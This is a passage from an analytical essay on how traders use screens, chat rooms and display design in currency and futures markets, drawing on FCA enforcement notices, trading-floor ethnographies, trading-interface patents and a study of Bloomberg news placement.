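The Barclays case shows how useful such information was. On the last trading day of a month, a dealer at another bank asked a Barclays dealer what the Barclays model predicted for that afternoon's fixes. The Barclays dealer replied that the model predicted sales of dollars but that others in the market expected the opposite. The same dealer then revealed an order to buy 160 million dollars at the fix for another desk at Barclays, which usually wanted about four million. The forecasts conflicted, but such a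 large order would certainly push in one direction. By 12.45 a dealer at a third bank had also reported a growing order to buy dollars.

### Half a minute on EBS

An episode in the Citi notice shows how private information and the shared display worked together. At 12.51 one day, a Citi dealer told dealers at other banks that Citi had 200 million euros to buy at the ECB fix. Two of the banks had euros to sell, 47 million and 39 million, which would have pushed the rate the wrong way for Citi. They matched these sales with parties outside the group and told Citi that the sales were no longer an obstacle. Two other banks transferred buy orders for 26 million and 49 million euros to Citi. Through these and further trades, Citi raised the amount it would buy for the fix to 542 million euros, while its own clients' orders came to 83 million.

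Citi then placed four orders on EBS, each larger than the last. Prices are in dollars per euro.

| Seconds before 1.15 | Euros Citi wanted to buy | Price Citi would pay | Best offer on EBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 million | 1.3216 | 1.32159 |
| 11 | 50 million | 1.3218 | 1.32176 |
| 6 | 100 million | 1.3220 | 1.3219 |
| 3 | 400 million | 1.3222 | 1.32205 |

Citi bid more than the best offer, so each order bought the cheapest euros first, then more expensive ones, and pushed the price up. In a little over half a minute, Citi made 73 per cent of all purchases on EBS. The first trade at 1.15 p.m. was at 1.3222, which the ECB later published as its rate. Citi had paid less than that on average, and it made 99,000 dollars by selling at the ECB rate. A client who bought a million euros at that rate paid 610 dollars more than they would have paid at the best offer fifteen seconds earlier.

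Someone watching EBS at another bank could see the price climb, but not that two banks had moved their sales out of the way or that two others had handed Citi their orders. The clients could not see these arrangements either. Citi had introduced automatic monitoring of its chat rooms in July 2011, but it failed to detect the conversations.

The FCA described chat between dealers at rival banks as common practice for most of the period and not inappropriate in itself. It also accepted that when one bank has to buy euros at a fix and another has to sell them, it is not always wrong for the two to trade with each other. The Bank of England had heard about such arrangements from a group of chief dealers it chaired.

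These accounts come from settlements with the banks. In *Christopher Ashton v FCA*, the Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, noted that the notices followed agreements that gave the banks a discount on their penalties. The notices are good evidence of what the FCA concluded and the banks agreed to settle, but they do not establish that any individual dealer committed an offence.

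### Which claim survives

A closed chat room appears on a screen, but it is selective in exactly the sense that Knorr Cetina and Preda use to define a network. A defender of the stronger claim could reply that the network had become part of the screen system, since Knorr Cetina says that the scopic system contains the channels through which dealers build and maintain relationships. But if a system counts as scopic just because its messages appear on screens, the contrast between pipes and scopes no longer distinguishes anything.

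The cases also suggest that ties alone do not coordinate the market. The five banks could not settle the euro's rate among themselves in a chat room. Citi had to buy from whoever was selling on EBS, because its dealer believed that the ECB would use the first EBS trade at 1.15. The group's private knowledge was profitable largely because so many outsiders relied on one public price. Other benchmarks may have required less trading. In 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission found that dealers had tried to influence benchmarks, including one for the Russian rouble, by coordinating either their trades or the indicative rates they submitted (*Release Number 7181-15*).

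Regulators pick out cases because something has gone wrong, so we can't tell from these notices how much of the market's ordinary business depended on private information. Later events partly support Knorr Cetina. Barclays told its dealers in the main currencies in writing to leave multibank chat rooms in October 2012, and Citi banned the rooms on its currency desks in January 2013. Currency trading continued and later grew, so the market can't have depended on the rooms. However, dealers could still talk to one another in other ways, and each bank still knows its own clients' orders before anyone else, including the many that it now matches internally.

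This evidence supports the claim that screens transcend networks, but not that they replaced them. A dealer with no friends in the market could find the going price and trade on it by pressing a button, which nobody could do in 1970. But that dealer would have learned of Citi's plans for the ECB fix only when the price began to climb, with fifteen seconds left.

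## How do dealers read a moving screen and anticipate the next price?

A practised dealer outside the chat room who saw the price jump four times in those fifteen seconds, just before a benchmark, might have guessed that a single bank was buying and that it would stop at 1.15. Dealers make guesses like this all day, using price movements to work out who is trading and what those traders will do to the price next.

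### Eyes on the screen, ears on the room

On the Zurich floor, currency dealers sat in rows of six to twelve desks, close enough to sense one another's mood. But they faced their screens, so in effect they sat back to back. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger call this a "face-to-screen" situation, in contrast to the face-to-face situation that sociologists usually study. Dealers kept their eyes on the screens, even while talking or shouting, and listened to the room. They ate lunch at their desks, and anyone who stepped out asked a colleague to watch the market.

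A dealer can sometimes learn more from a shout than from a screen. *The Market as an Object of Attachment*, by Knorr Cetina and Bruegger, includes one trader's comparison of the two. When a salesperson shouted that a particular American bank needed a price for 50 million in marks against Swiss francs, he considered the message "100% transparent". On the bulletin board, he might see that a colleague had bought 50 million for a Scandinavian trading desk, but not the price or the buyer's name. Everyone who heard the shout also knew that a large trade was about to happen, while readers of the bulletin board learned of a trade only after it was done.

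Dealers learned the job in the same way. A chief trader said that nobody picks up currency trading from a book. Beginners watch an experienced dealer answer the phone and take positions, and they overhear how he talks. Bad habits apparently spread this way too. The same trader warned that if the dollar-franc dealer behaved "like a pig", everybody else would be doing so within two months.

Other trading rooms worked in similar ways. *Unpacking Collaboration* (Heath, Jirotka and colleagues, 1993) examines how share dealers at a securities house in the City of London combine the work they do alone with the work they do together. For *Nervöse Märkte* ("nervous markets"), the ethnographer Stefan Laube (2016) observed the gestures and emotions with which traders communicate prices and decisions. In a later article, Laube (2017) argues that when the future is extremely uncertain, traders' decisions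 are shaped by the highly charged atmosphere of the trading room as well as by their own thinking. People in the business liken the room to a madhouse and contrast it with a normal office.

The chapter *First Impressions*, by contrast, describes a quiet, orderly trading room at a firm called International Securities in 1999. Information technology had replaced loud talk as the main way of exchanging information, and the manager came to think of the room as a place for interpreting and debating economic news. The Zurich fieldwork took place during the same years, so shouting can't have been essential to trading on screens in general. In Zurich, too, some information that dealers once had to overhear was moving into text, since the bank began to introduce its bulletin boards in 1996 and 1997. Debating with colleagues can help a dealer form a view for the day, but it is presumably too slow to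 help with a price that lasts two seconds.

### Guessing who is behind a price

Dealers infer what their counterparts at other banks are doing from the prices they ask for, the messages they send and the price moves they cause. A request on the conversational system is especially informative because it identifies the caller. The caller's code and the amount appear on the screens of all the dealers at the desk who trade that currency. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger note that a request from a large hedge fund or an important investment bank may be a danger signal, since such a caller can move the market.

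The dealer who receives a request tries to guess whether the caller wants to buy or sell, and may adjust the quote accordingly. A dealer who expects the caller to buy dollars can raise both the buying and selling prices slightly, which makes the purchase more expensive. The caller can also learn from the quote, because a dealer who bids more than everyone else probably wants dollars.

Suppose a fund wants to buy 50 million dollars and asks five banks for a price on ten million each. It waits until all five have answered before it buys from any of them. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger report that callers use this tactic because a bank that learned of the purchase early could buy dollars itself and push up the price. Once the fund buys, each of the five dealers is short ten million dollars and knows about only one trade. They all turn to the electronic broker to cover. The first takes the best offer,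 and by the time the fifth gets there, the cheap offers are gone.

A dealer who has been caught like this before may suspect from the speed of the price rise that the fund bought far more than ten million. The dealer might then buy more dollars than the bank needs to cover its position, hoping to sell the rest to the slower banks. But the price could be rising for some other reason, which would leave the dealer with unwanted dollars.

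Dealers make these judgements with little direct knowledge. The trader who called the market 99.99999 per cent anonymous said the part he knew first hand was "extremely small". Dealers also have no time to investigate once a request arrives, so they gather information between deals and keep some conversations open all day to do so.

### A message about 150 million marks

Before telling his friend in London about the 150 million marks, the Zurich dealer warned that the dollar was falling, then bought 15 million dollars anyway. If the dollar fell another ten points (0.0010 francs) before he could sell them, his bank would lose 15,000 francs. Either he was not very sure of his forecast, he expected to resell the dollars within seconds, or he thought the relationship was worth the risk.

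After that deal came his news about the marks.

| What he typed | Reported or inferred | What the London dealer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "BUYING DM SFR HERE" | Reported: the Zurich floor is buying marks with francs | Expect marks to rise while the buying lasts |
| "AROUND 150 MI" | Reported, but only as a rough amount | Treat the purchase as large enough to move the price, or offer to sell marks to Zurich |
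| "BUT LOOKS DAMN TOPP[IS]H HERE" | Inferred: the price of marks is close to its peak | Hold off buying marks, or prepare to sell some |
| "THINKING", followed by another bank's name and "ON THE TOP" | Inferred: another Swiss bank is selling marks at this level | Expect more selling if the price rises, and watch for that bank elsewhere |

The first two entries concern his own bank, so he was in a good position to know. But he traded dollars against francs, and each dealer on the floor handled only one major pair. A colleague was therefore probably buying the marks, and he may have heard about it across the room. If so, what he heard in Zurich appeared moments later on a single screen in London.

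Even from these entries, the London dealer could not tell what price Zurich was paying, whether a client had ordered the marks or, most importantly, how many the floor still had to buy. If the floor had 100 million left to buy, the price would probably rise further. If it had finished, the largest buyer the London dealer knew of had just left the market.

The word "thinking" shows that the final entry is a guess, and the transcript does not include the basis for it. In the paper, the suspected seller has the same code as the bank whose London dealer had bought ten million dollars from Zurich at 9.23 that morning, so the Zurich dealer had seen one of the bank's trades firsthand. But that trade is no evidence for his suspicion, because the bank paid out francs in it, whereas selling marks for francs would bring francs in.

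The London dealer also had to consider why the Zurich dealer was passing all this on. Telling him about a large purchase was risky, because he could have bought marks first and driven up the price for Zurich. But if he believed the remark that the price was near its top and sold marks, the Zurich floor could complete its purchase more cheaply. There is no sign in the transcript that the Zurich dealer intended this, and it would have put a valuable friendship at risk. Still, Knorr Cetina and Bruegger acknowledge that some dealers use their trades as signals to influence others. A careful recipient would compare the message with the screen. If marks kept rising to about the same price and then falling back, somebody was probably selling there.

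### Two people watching a bird

The London dealer could make that comparison because the two of them were following the same prices, like Schutz's two people watching a bird. Schutz stressed that the flight unfolds step by step for both watchers at the same time, while, as he put it, "we are growing older together". Two dealers can disagree about whether a price rise will last and still each be confident that the other has seen it.

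That confidence helps a dealer anticipate what others will do. Governments and central banks publish many economic figures at set times, and dealers all over the world prepare for them. Suppose a figure for American unemployment is much worse than expected. Each dealer knows that the others are seeing it and deciding what to do at the same moment, so each has to work out both what the figure means for the dollar and how the others will respond in the next few seconds. In the days of the telex, a dealer could not know who had already received the news.

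The market, unlike the bird, changes course in response to its watchers' opinions. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger explain this with another of Schutz's ideas, the distinction between "in-order-to" and "because" motives. One dealer sells dollars in order to take a profit. A second dealer sees the price fall and sells because of that. The first dealer's purpose has given the second a reason to sell, and a third dealer who foresees this sequence can try to sell before the second does.

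One Zurich trader told Knorr Cetina and Bruegger that he tried to find out "where the market hurts". Suppose he and most other dealers have bought dollars in the hope of a rise, but the dollar stops rising. One of them gives up and sells. The buyer already holds more dollars than he wants, so he sells too, and the next buyer does the same. Each sale adds to the pressure on the next holder, and the price falls faster and faster. The trader said this happens only when dealers collectively hold the wrong position. He pictured such worst cases in advance and hedged his positions by making other trades that would offset part of the loss.

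This is a sensible theory of how prices fall, but the trader needed to know how many dollars other dealers held. His screens showed only his bank's position. He had to estimate everyone else's from conversations, large trades he had heard about, and the dollar's failure to rise on good news. If dealers rely on the same signs, they may make the same mistake.

### The market as an object of attachment

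Traders often talked about everyone else in the market as one thing. One trader called the market "a greater being" and said that its shape changed all the time. When Knorr Cetina asked what he meant by shape, he pointed to the price movements on his screen and described where he would buy and sell. For him, the greater being was at least partly a practical way of thinking, because he could follow a pattern in the price but not thousands of individual strangers. The floor's chief trader similarly said that trading was a contest between a trader and the market, not between one trader and another.

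Knorr Cetina and Bruegger developed this into a theory of attachment. They start from the historian of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, who used the term "epistemic thing" for whatever a scientist is investigating. In their version, such an object is never complete, and every answer raises new questions. A market is like this because prices and circumstances keep changing while dealers try to understand them.

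Knorr Cetina and Bruegger then add an idea from the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, that people are driven by a sense of lack that nothing finally satisfies. Traders had many reasons to feel this lack. Management set each of them a yearly target, more successful colleagues sat a few desks away, and they had to make up any loss. They also never had enough information. If the bulletin board reported a purchase without the price, for example, a trader would telephone contacts to find it out. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger argue that this constant wanting makes traders well suited to a market where there is always more to find out. They regard the bond between traders and the market as a kind of social relationship, because the market gives traders a way to prove themselves and traders keep the market going by quoting prices.

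As evidence, the paper reports that traders said they became part of the market only when they took a position, and that after losses they said they had been "hammered" or "killed". Some who left the job bought small handheld Reuters screens to stay in touch. More recently, Coral studied the trading floor of an investment bank in Istanbul in *The haptic visuality of financial trading* (2024). She borrows the word "haptic", which refers to touch, from film studies, and argues that traders engage with markets on screens through their bodies and feelings as well as their eyes.

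Money offers a simpler explanation for much of this. A trader's yearly bonus was often several times their salary, and the bank calculated each spot trader's profit or loss at the end of every day. Most people in that position would find it hard to look away from the price. Some traders also had investments of their own, which might account for a few of the handheld screens. Money does not explain everything, since Knorr Cetina and Bruegger report that traders also cared about winning and their reputations. But people can want those things without having a relationship with the market.

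The idea that the market gives and takes is also doubtful. When Knorr Cetina and Bruegger explain what the market literally "wants" from a trader, they point to requests for prices, which come from people at other banks. A trader's relationship with the market may therefore be a relationship with many people, most of whom the trader can't identify. *Technology and (Post-)Sociality in the Financial Market* compares Knorr Cetina and Bruegger's claims about shared experience and attachment with interviews of finance workers, and concludes that the claims need refining.

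### Does the feeling predict prices?

The chief options trader in Zurich made the most ambitious claim about this attachment. He said that a trader who is part of the market notices every small shift, senses when the market becomes nervous, and can tell when demand is much greater than supply. He thought that few people have this feeling, but that those who do can anticipate the market and act accordingly. He also said the feeling is incredibly difficult to recover after time away.

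Knorr Cetina and Bruegger describe the feeling as an ability to recognise patterns that comes from long experience. This is plausible, since someone who watches the same few displays for thousands of hours may well learn regularities that are hard to put into words. However, most items on the options trader's list describe the present. Noticing that demand exceeds supply is profitable only if the price has not yet risen to reflect it.

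The interviews can't show whether traders' feeling for the market predicts prices. Knorr Cetina and Bruegger asked traders to describe the feeling, but did not have them write down forecasts and then check the results. Traders are likely to remember the times when their hunches were right. The researchers also spoke only to fully trained dealers with at least a year's experience, and those who had failed early had presumably left. If forty dealers guessed at random and each had an even chance of a good year, about five would have three good years in a row, and all five might sincerely report a feeling for the market.

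Profits are not much better evidence that a dealer can predict prices. The star dealer on the Zurich floor, who traded dollars against francs, could trade several billion dollars in a day and make or lose up to half a million for the bank. Suppose he bought a billion dollars at 1.4062 francs and sold a billion at 1.4067, the two prices he quoted to London on the morning of 25 November. He would earn 500,000 francs from the spread without predicting anything. In practice he often quoted narrower spreads and could not match every purchase with a sale at once, so his daily total must also have included gains or losses from price movements, but it does not show how much came from each source.

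A colleague explained his success differently. The star preferred trading dollars against francs because that market was small enough for one trader to influence, whereas the market in dollars and marks was too big. He was also good at holding on to a position and pushing it through after others had given up. If the colleague was right, some of the star's apparent foresight came from moving the price himself.

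A fair test would have dealers record which way they expect the price to go before it moves, ideally without access to their clients' orders. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that the latest move will continue. If chance would make a dealer right half the time and the dealer is right 52 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 2,500 independent forecasts to put the result two standard errors above chance, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

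The same precautions apply to bodily signals. A faster heartbeat after a price has fallen could be a reaction to losing money, so researchers would have to measure heart rate before the price moves and see whether it improves on forecasts made from the displayed prices alone. They could also test the options trader's remark about time away. If the feeling is a skill that depends on constant watching, dealers should forecast worse on their first days back from a holiday than they did before they left.

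## How does the design of a display change what traders notice?

Dealers can develop a feel only for the information that reaches them, and a screen's designer chooses what it shows. The effect of such choices is easiest to see where traders switched from one kind of display to another. The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom worked as a runner at the Chicago Board of Trade, where traders bought and sold bond futures by shouting in a pit, and then trained in London to trade German bond futures online. (A future is a standard contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a set date. Unlike most currency and bond deals, it trades on an exchange.) Zaloom (2003), in *Ambiguous Numbers*, argues that traders in both markets received information as numbers, but that the pit and the screen presented the numbers differently, which changed how traders worked with them.

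### From the pit to two coloured bars

Traders in the pit communicated numbers by voice and by hand. A palm facing outwards meant an offer to sell and a palm facing inwards meant a bid to buy, while the fingers showed the quantity and the last digits of the price. *Out of the Pits*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's review of Zaloom's book in the London Review of Books, describes what else traders could see and hear. They could see who was bidding and knew roughly how much that person usually traded. The brokers with the biggest orders stood on the top step. Traders could hear a voice go from loud to panicky, see a neighbour start to fidget, and learn from the level of noise. When a broker with a large and predictable customer walked in, other traders could prepare before he bid.

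An online trader looked at two bars on a screen, a red one for offers and a blue one for bids. Each bar had a segment for every permitted price, and a number in the segment gave the total quantity offered or bid for at that price. A box beside the bars showed the price of the last trade. The trader no longer had the names, faces, voices and noise of the pit, but could now see total quantities that nobody in a crowded pit could have counted.

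The change also replaced one kind of mistake with another. In the pit, the two sides to a trade each wrote their own ticket, and people in Chicago told MacKenzie that the tickets disagreed in as many as 5 to 10 per cent of cases. An exchange's computer makes a single record for both sides, which should end such disagreements. But at Perkins Silver, the London firm where Zaloom trained, traders had to learn not to press the wrong mouse button. Pit traders had to turn a whole hand round to switch from buying to selling. On screen, Zaloom explains in *Out of the Pits*, the left button joined the traders bidding to buy, and the right button sold to them. Even experienced traders sometimes confused the two and ended up with the opposite of the position they wanted.

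Many floor traders failed to make the move to screens. Freddie, a trader at the firm who had come from the London futures exchange LIFFE, estimated that 40 per cent of his friends there had tried it and that about 85 per cent of those had given up, which would leave about 6 per cent of his friends still trading on screens. His own best month so far had brought in £800. This is one man's estimate, and the display doesn't explain all of these failures. Floor traders also lost the brokers who had sent them business in return for favours, and they now had to compete with people who had never needed to trade in a pit.

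Even a simple, accurate use of colour can mislead traders. MacKenzie, in *Humming the Wedding March*, a draft of his review, describes a system in which the box showing the last price turned green if the price was higher than in the previous trade, turned red if it was lower, and stayed white if it was the same. Suppose the best bid stays at 105.20 and the best offer at 105.21. One trader sells at the bid, another buys at the offer, and a third sells at the bid. The box turns green and then red, although the market has not moved. The box would also be green after a steep fall from 105.40 if the last two trades were at 105.20 and then 105.21. The colour compares only the last two trades, but a trader who glances at it may want to know how the price has moved over the last ten minutes.

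### Reading people back into the numbers

Zaloom's colleagues looked for the traders behind the numbers. They watched for sudden changes in the quantity at one price, especially changes of a large round amount. If the bids at a price jumped from 471 to 971, they assumed that a large trader had placed an order for 500. Several smaller orders could have produced the same jump, but a single large one was more likely.

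Traders also tried to work out whether a big player intended to trade. A "spoofer" places large orders that he does not want filled, to make others believe that the price is about to move. Suppose he has 20 contracts to sell while the best bid is 105.20 and the best offer is 105.21. He adds bids for 500 contracts at 105.19. Other traders see the blue bid numbers rise, conclude that buyers outnumber sellers, and start to buy. The spoofer sells his 20 contracts at 105.23 and cancels the 500 bids before anyone can sell to him.

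A trader who recognised the trick could sell at 105.23 too, which Zaloom's colleagues called riding the spoofer's tail. A braver trader with plenty of money could sell contracts to the spoofer himself and wait for him to lose his nerve. Both had to act before they could be sure it was a trick, and even a large bid that disappears may have come from somebody who changed their mind.

When trading software leaves out names, some traders use the quantity field to make themselves recognisable. According to the London Review of Books, a buyer may ask for 10,000,467 shares instead of ten million, so that the last three digits serve as a code name.

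Other identities came more from the traders' imagination. At Perkins Silver, people trading German bond futures identified their opponents by the time of day. Before 1 p.m., they blamed whatever happened on "the Germans", whom they considered inflexible and dishonest and suspected of receiving tips from the German central bank. After American traders came online at 1 p.m., the opponent became "Chicago", which the Perkins Silver traders admired for its aggressive style.

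The time of day is a reasonable clue to who is trading. The room's one source of actual names was a loudspeaker, over which a voice from the Chicago pits called out bids and offers and occasionally identified a bank. The voice so often announced that Merrill Lynch was selling that it became a running joke. But Zaloom describes no way for the traders to check whether a particular bid on the screen came from Frankfurt, so their picture of the Germans may have reflected prejudice as much as experience.

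### A plan to put the traders on the screen

Parikh and Lohse (1995), in *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading*, a paper for a conference on human-computer interaction, proposed a screen meant to keep what the pit offered traders. They started from the weaknesses of Globex, the electronic system that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange ran with Reuters. Globex handled about 6,000 contracts a day, while the exchange's pits handled more than 550,000.

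Globex opened only after the pits had closed for the day, so its low volume is weak evidence about its design. Parikh and Lohse acknowledged this but thought the design mattered much more than the hours. Their best evidence was how much work it took to enter an order. A trader selected a contract, chose an action in one dialog box and typed a price and quantity in another. Accepting a displayed price took about five seconds, and placing a new bid or offer took about ten.

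By Parikh and Lohse's figures, entering 60 new orders on Globex would take only ten minutes, though they doubted that anyone could match the average pit trader's 60 trades an hour on it. The time spent typing must have been more of a problem when prices moved. If the price changes every five seconds, an order that takes ten seconds to type is out of date before it arrives. When a trader changed an order, Globex also moved it to the back of the queue at its price, whereas a pit trader only had to change the hand signal.

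Their other argument concerned what traders notice about one another. They quote a scene that Leo Melamed, a leading figure at the exchange, described in 1977. A large trader who has been buying walks into the pit after the price has fallen. One trader expects him to buy more, and buys at once to close out a bet on a further fall. Another expects him to give up and sell, so he sells first. A small trader buys a contract or two, hoping for a quick rise. The large trader may then leave without doing anything. These trades made it easier for everyone else to buy and sell, and Melamed argued that a computer could not reproduce them.

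This is a made-up scene in an essay against automation. Its traders were guessing, and some guessed wrong. But they could not have made those guesses from Globex, because an order book does not show people who are only thinking of trading.

Parikh and Lohse wanted to draw a pit on the screen and fill it with icons, each showing a trader's initials, price and quantity. White icons would represent buyers and black ones sellers, with those who did more business nearer the centre. A user would click on an icon to trade with that person. They also considered making orders expire after ten seconds unless the trader renewed them, just as a pit trader has to keep shouting for an offer to stand. LIFFE's electronic system already had the ten-second rule.

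The paper describes a prototype still under development and reports no trial with traders. To save space, Parikh and Lohse planned to show icons only for people with orders in the market, so the display would also have left out Melamed's visitor, who had none.

The patent *User interface for an electronic trading system* includes a similar pit view, in which a user can click on a trader's icon to start a conversation. It mainly proposes showing every waiting order as a shape beside a price scale, with larger shapes for larger quantities. The inventors contrast this with systems that show only the best bid and offer. They claim that a trader who sees bids pile up will recognise growing demand and can buy while the price still seems low.

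This claim has two problems. If all traders have the same display, as the patent intends, they will see the demand at the same moment, and the price will rise before most of them can profit. The second problem is that spoofers depend on traders who reason this way. Someone who sees only the best bid can't be fooled by 500 contracts waiting one step below it. A display that shows more of the order book accurately reports more orders, but it also lets a spoofer mislead more traders.

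Parikh and Lohse expected traders' acceptance of screens to stay limited until designers found a way to convey more of what happened on the floor. But the pits emptied after 2000, while traders' screens still showed little more than coloured bars. Outside customers liked electronic trading because it gave them cheap, direct access to the market, and they had never been able to see the faces in the pit anyway. *Mechanizing the Merc* (MacKenzie, 2015) links the later history of the same exchange to the rise of high-frequency trading, in which computer programs trade at great speed and do not need a picture of the pit.

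### When the price moves before the click

Trading software often lists prices in a column, with the highest at the top and the quantity waiting to be traded beside each price. In many versions, a trader can place an order by clicking next to a price. The designer has to decide what happens to this column when the market moves.

In a fixed column, each price keeps its row, and the quantities move up or down past it. Traders see a rise in the market as upward movement, but a large rise can push the best prices out of view. In a column that recentres, the best bid and offer stay in the middle and the prices change rows, so traders never have to search for the market. However, a rise then appears mainly as a change of digits, which is probably harder to notice in peripheral vision.

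The difference becomes expensive when the market moves after a trader has pointed at a price but before the click. Suppose the best bid for a bond future is 105.20 and the best offer is 105.21, and each step of 0.01 is worth ten euros per contract. A trader decides to buy ten contracts at 105.21 and moves the pointer to that row. A click will send an order to buy at the price in the row, or at a lower price if one is available. Just before the trader clicks, the market moves two steps. Assume that at least ten contracts are on offer at the new best price, and that the recentring column adjusts at once.

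| Market before the click | Fixed column | Column that recentres at once |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Buys at 105.21 | Buys at 105.21 |
| Best offer rises to 105.23 | Order waits at 105.21 and may never trade | Buys at 105.23, for 200 euros more than intended |
| Best offer falls to 105.19 | Buys at 105.19 | Buys at 105.19 |

If the market rises just before the trader clicks, the recentred column moves a new price, 105.23, under the pointer, and the trader buys at a price they did not choose. With the fixed column, the price under the pointer stays the same, so the trader pays no more than they meant to but may not get the contracts.

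Whether it is worse to miss the trade or to buy at the wrong price depends on why the trader was buying. Someone hoping for a small profit can let the trade go, so a fixed column suits them if they care most about the price. But a trader who sold ten contracts earlier and is trying to limit a loss has to trade now, so a recentring column suits them better. If they miss the purchase and the market reaches 105.30 before they try again, they will pay 900 euros more than at 105.21. An accidental purchase at 105.23 would have cost them only 200 euros more.

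Another patent, Google Patents' *Repositioning of market information on trading screens*, describes a way to combine the two. The software can keep the column still while the market stays within set limits and recentre it when the market moves beyond them, either instantly or in a gradual glide. The inventors say that a slow glide avoids distracting the trader and prevents mistakes in entering orders. They also claim that the display helps traders absorb market information and puts little load on their memory.

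A patent doesn't require a trial with traders, so these benefits are only claims. The mistake is real enough, but it is less clear that the invention prevents it. With limits of five steps on either side, the two-step move in the example would leave the column where it was, and the trader would not make the mistake. The column would then shift mainly after large moves, when traders are likely to be in the greatest hurry. If the column glides, they have a chance to see the row moving away, but a click partway through still selects whatever price is under the pointer.

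### One share, several displays

Traders can also design displays for themselves. Beunza and Stark (2004), in *Tools of the Trade*, studied the quiet trading room at International Securities, a pseudonym for a large bank's New York office. They made sixty half-day visits over more than two years, closely observed three of the room's ten desks, and interviewed traders. The traders practised modern arbitrage, which means comparing related securities and betting that a discrepancy between their prices will disappear.

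Beunza and Stark contrast arbitrage with two older ways of looking at a share. A value investor reads a company's accounts to estimate what the share is really worth. A momentum trader ignores the company and studies a chart of the price to see where other people are taking it. An arbitrage trader compares the share with something else. Each desk at the bank had its own principle for making this comparison, with its own measures and instruments, which Beunza and Stark call "optics". One desk specialised in mergers, for example, and another in stock indexes.

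A simplified merger shows why the choice of display matters. Suppose company A has agreed to buy company B by exchanging one A share for each B share. A's shares trade at 50 dollars and B's at 47, and traders expect B's shares to drop to 40 if the deal collapses. Ignoring interest, B's share price implies a 70 per cent chance that the deal will go through, because 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47.

Now A falls to 48 dollars while B stays at 47. Neither a price list nor a price chart shows any change in B. But the gap between the two shares has shrunk from three dollars to one, and the implied chance of a merger has risen to 87.5 per cent. A trader whose screen plots the gap will notice immediately. A trader on an index desk, who compares a whole basket of shares with the price of a future on the index, may see only a slightly cheaper basket.

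These traders all receive the same price for B, but some of them see no event in it, so a common price feed does not guarantee that people notice the same events. This complicates the idea that dealers share a market because they watch the same thing, as Schutz's two people watched a bird. Knorr Cetina's currency dealers had a simpler object in common, since the dollar's rate against the franc is a single number that everyone wants to know.

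Beunza and Stark also object to treating the screen as the place where trading happens, and criticise Knorr Cetina and Bruegger for dismissing the physical room. In their view, information that everybody receives at once gives nobody an advantage, so profits depend on interpreting it better. They found that traders did this partly by combining the viewpoints of different desks, which was possible because the desks shared a room. The merger trader could find out what the index trader thought of the same share, which a price feed would not have shown.

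Knorr Cetina and Bruegger described at length how dealers listened to the room while they watched their screens, so "dismissing" is too strong. The two pairs of researchers also observed different jobs. A merger may take months, so there is plenty of time to consult a colleague, while a currency dealer has seconds to quote a price. Beunza and Stark report that the bank's trading room made considerably more than the industry average and attribute this to shared interpretation. They did not study a comparable room without it, so the traders' skill, the bank's money or good luck could also explain the profits. The cause of the profits doesn't affect their main point, which is that deciding what to plot on a screen is part of trading and that these traders worked it out with other people.

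Trading firms still have to decide who should design such tools. In *From the Lab to the Trading Floor* (2024), an episode of the trading firm Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, Erin Murphy, a designer at the firm, says that experts there are used to building tools for themselves. She doubts that this will keep working as the firm grows, because a tool that is obvious to the engineer who wrote it may confuse the next person. She interviews users about what they are trying to do and draws the process for them. This can reveal what users want to see, but not whether seeing it would improve their trading.

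### Where the headline sits

Bloomberg accidentally made it possible to measure a display's effect by giving stories of similar importance different positions on its terminal's news screen. Fedyk (2024), in *Front‐Page News*, compares these stories and finds that in the ten minutes after publication, trading volume was 240 per cent higher, or 3.4 times as high, for the shares in prominently placed stories. Price movements, in either direction, were 176 per cent larger.

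The comparison depends on how Bloomberg arranged news on its screen. Headlines ran in a scrolling list, and each new one pushed the older ones down. Above the list, up to three stories by Bloomberg's own journalists stayed in place, in positions Fedyk calls the front page. According to an earlier draft, *Front Page News* (Fedyk 2017), stories that editors marked as "primary important" always went to the front page and usually stayed for half an hour to an hour. A "secondary important" story went there only if a place was free when it was published.

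If news of a drug approval comes out at 10.05, when two major stories are on the front page, it takes the third place. If a similar approval comes out at 10.20, when all three places are taken, it goes into the scrolling list and soon drops out of sight. The editors consider the two stories equally important, and their positions differ because of the other news that morning. Fedyk collected 4,887 secondary stories about American shares, published between March 2014 and December 2015, along with 1,419 primary ones.

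Editors might still have put the more important secondary stories on the front page, so she showed headlines to 150 finance professionals from banks, investment managers, hedge funds and private equity firms without revealing where the stories had appeared. When they compared a front-page secondary story with one from the scrolling list, they judged the front-page story more important 48 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. A smaller survey of 27 business students had similar results.

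The survey could easily have missed a slight difference in importance between stories, because professionals agreed with the editors only 61 per cent of the time even when comparing a primary story with a secondary one. But a slight difference would be unlikely to more than triple trading volume. Fedyk also considered whether traders react more when there is little other news, which is when front-page places are free. Among stories that missed the front page, those published at quiet times had, if anything, weaker effects.

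In the draft, position mattered more than importance in some respects. Fedyk compared primary and secondary stories that had all reached the front page and found no reliable difference in trading volume. The primary stories moved prices 66 per cent more over ten minutes, but the effect of position was much larger. Prices fully reflected front-page stories within about an hour but took days to catch up with other stories, although every subscriber could have read those immediately.

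Fedyk attributes this to limited attention, meaning that fewer people notice a story in the scrolling list. Trading volumes alone can't rule out another explanation, that a story's position also changes what traders expect from one another. A trader who sees a story on the front page knows that many others are looking at it too, and may hurry to trade before they do. The same trader might read an equally important story further down and wait, assuming that few people have seen it.

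The figures also don't show which part of the design attracted readers. A front-page story stood at the top, stayed visible for longer and, according to the draft, appeared in yellow type, and any of these could have had an effect. The figures don't identify who was trading, either. The professionals in the survey only judged headlines, while the trades came from anyone who dealt in American shares, whether or not they had a Bloomberg terminal.

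A story's position on the screen probably matters less to currency and government bond dealers when they are already waiting for the news. A dealer who has prepared all morning for an unemployment figure will find it wherever it appears. An unexpected story about a central bank is more like the stories Fedyk studied, and its position could well determine how many dealers see it in time.

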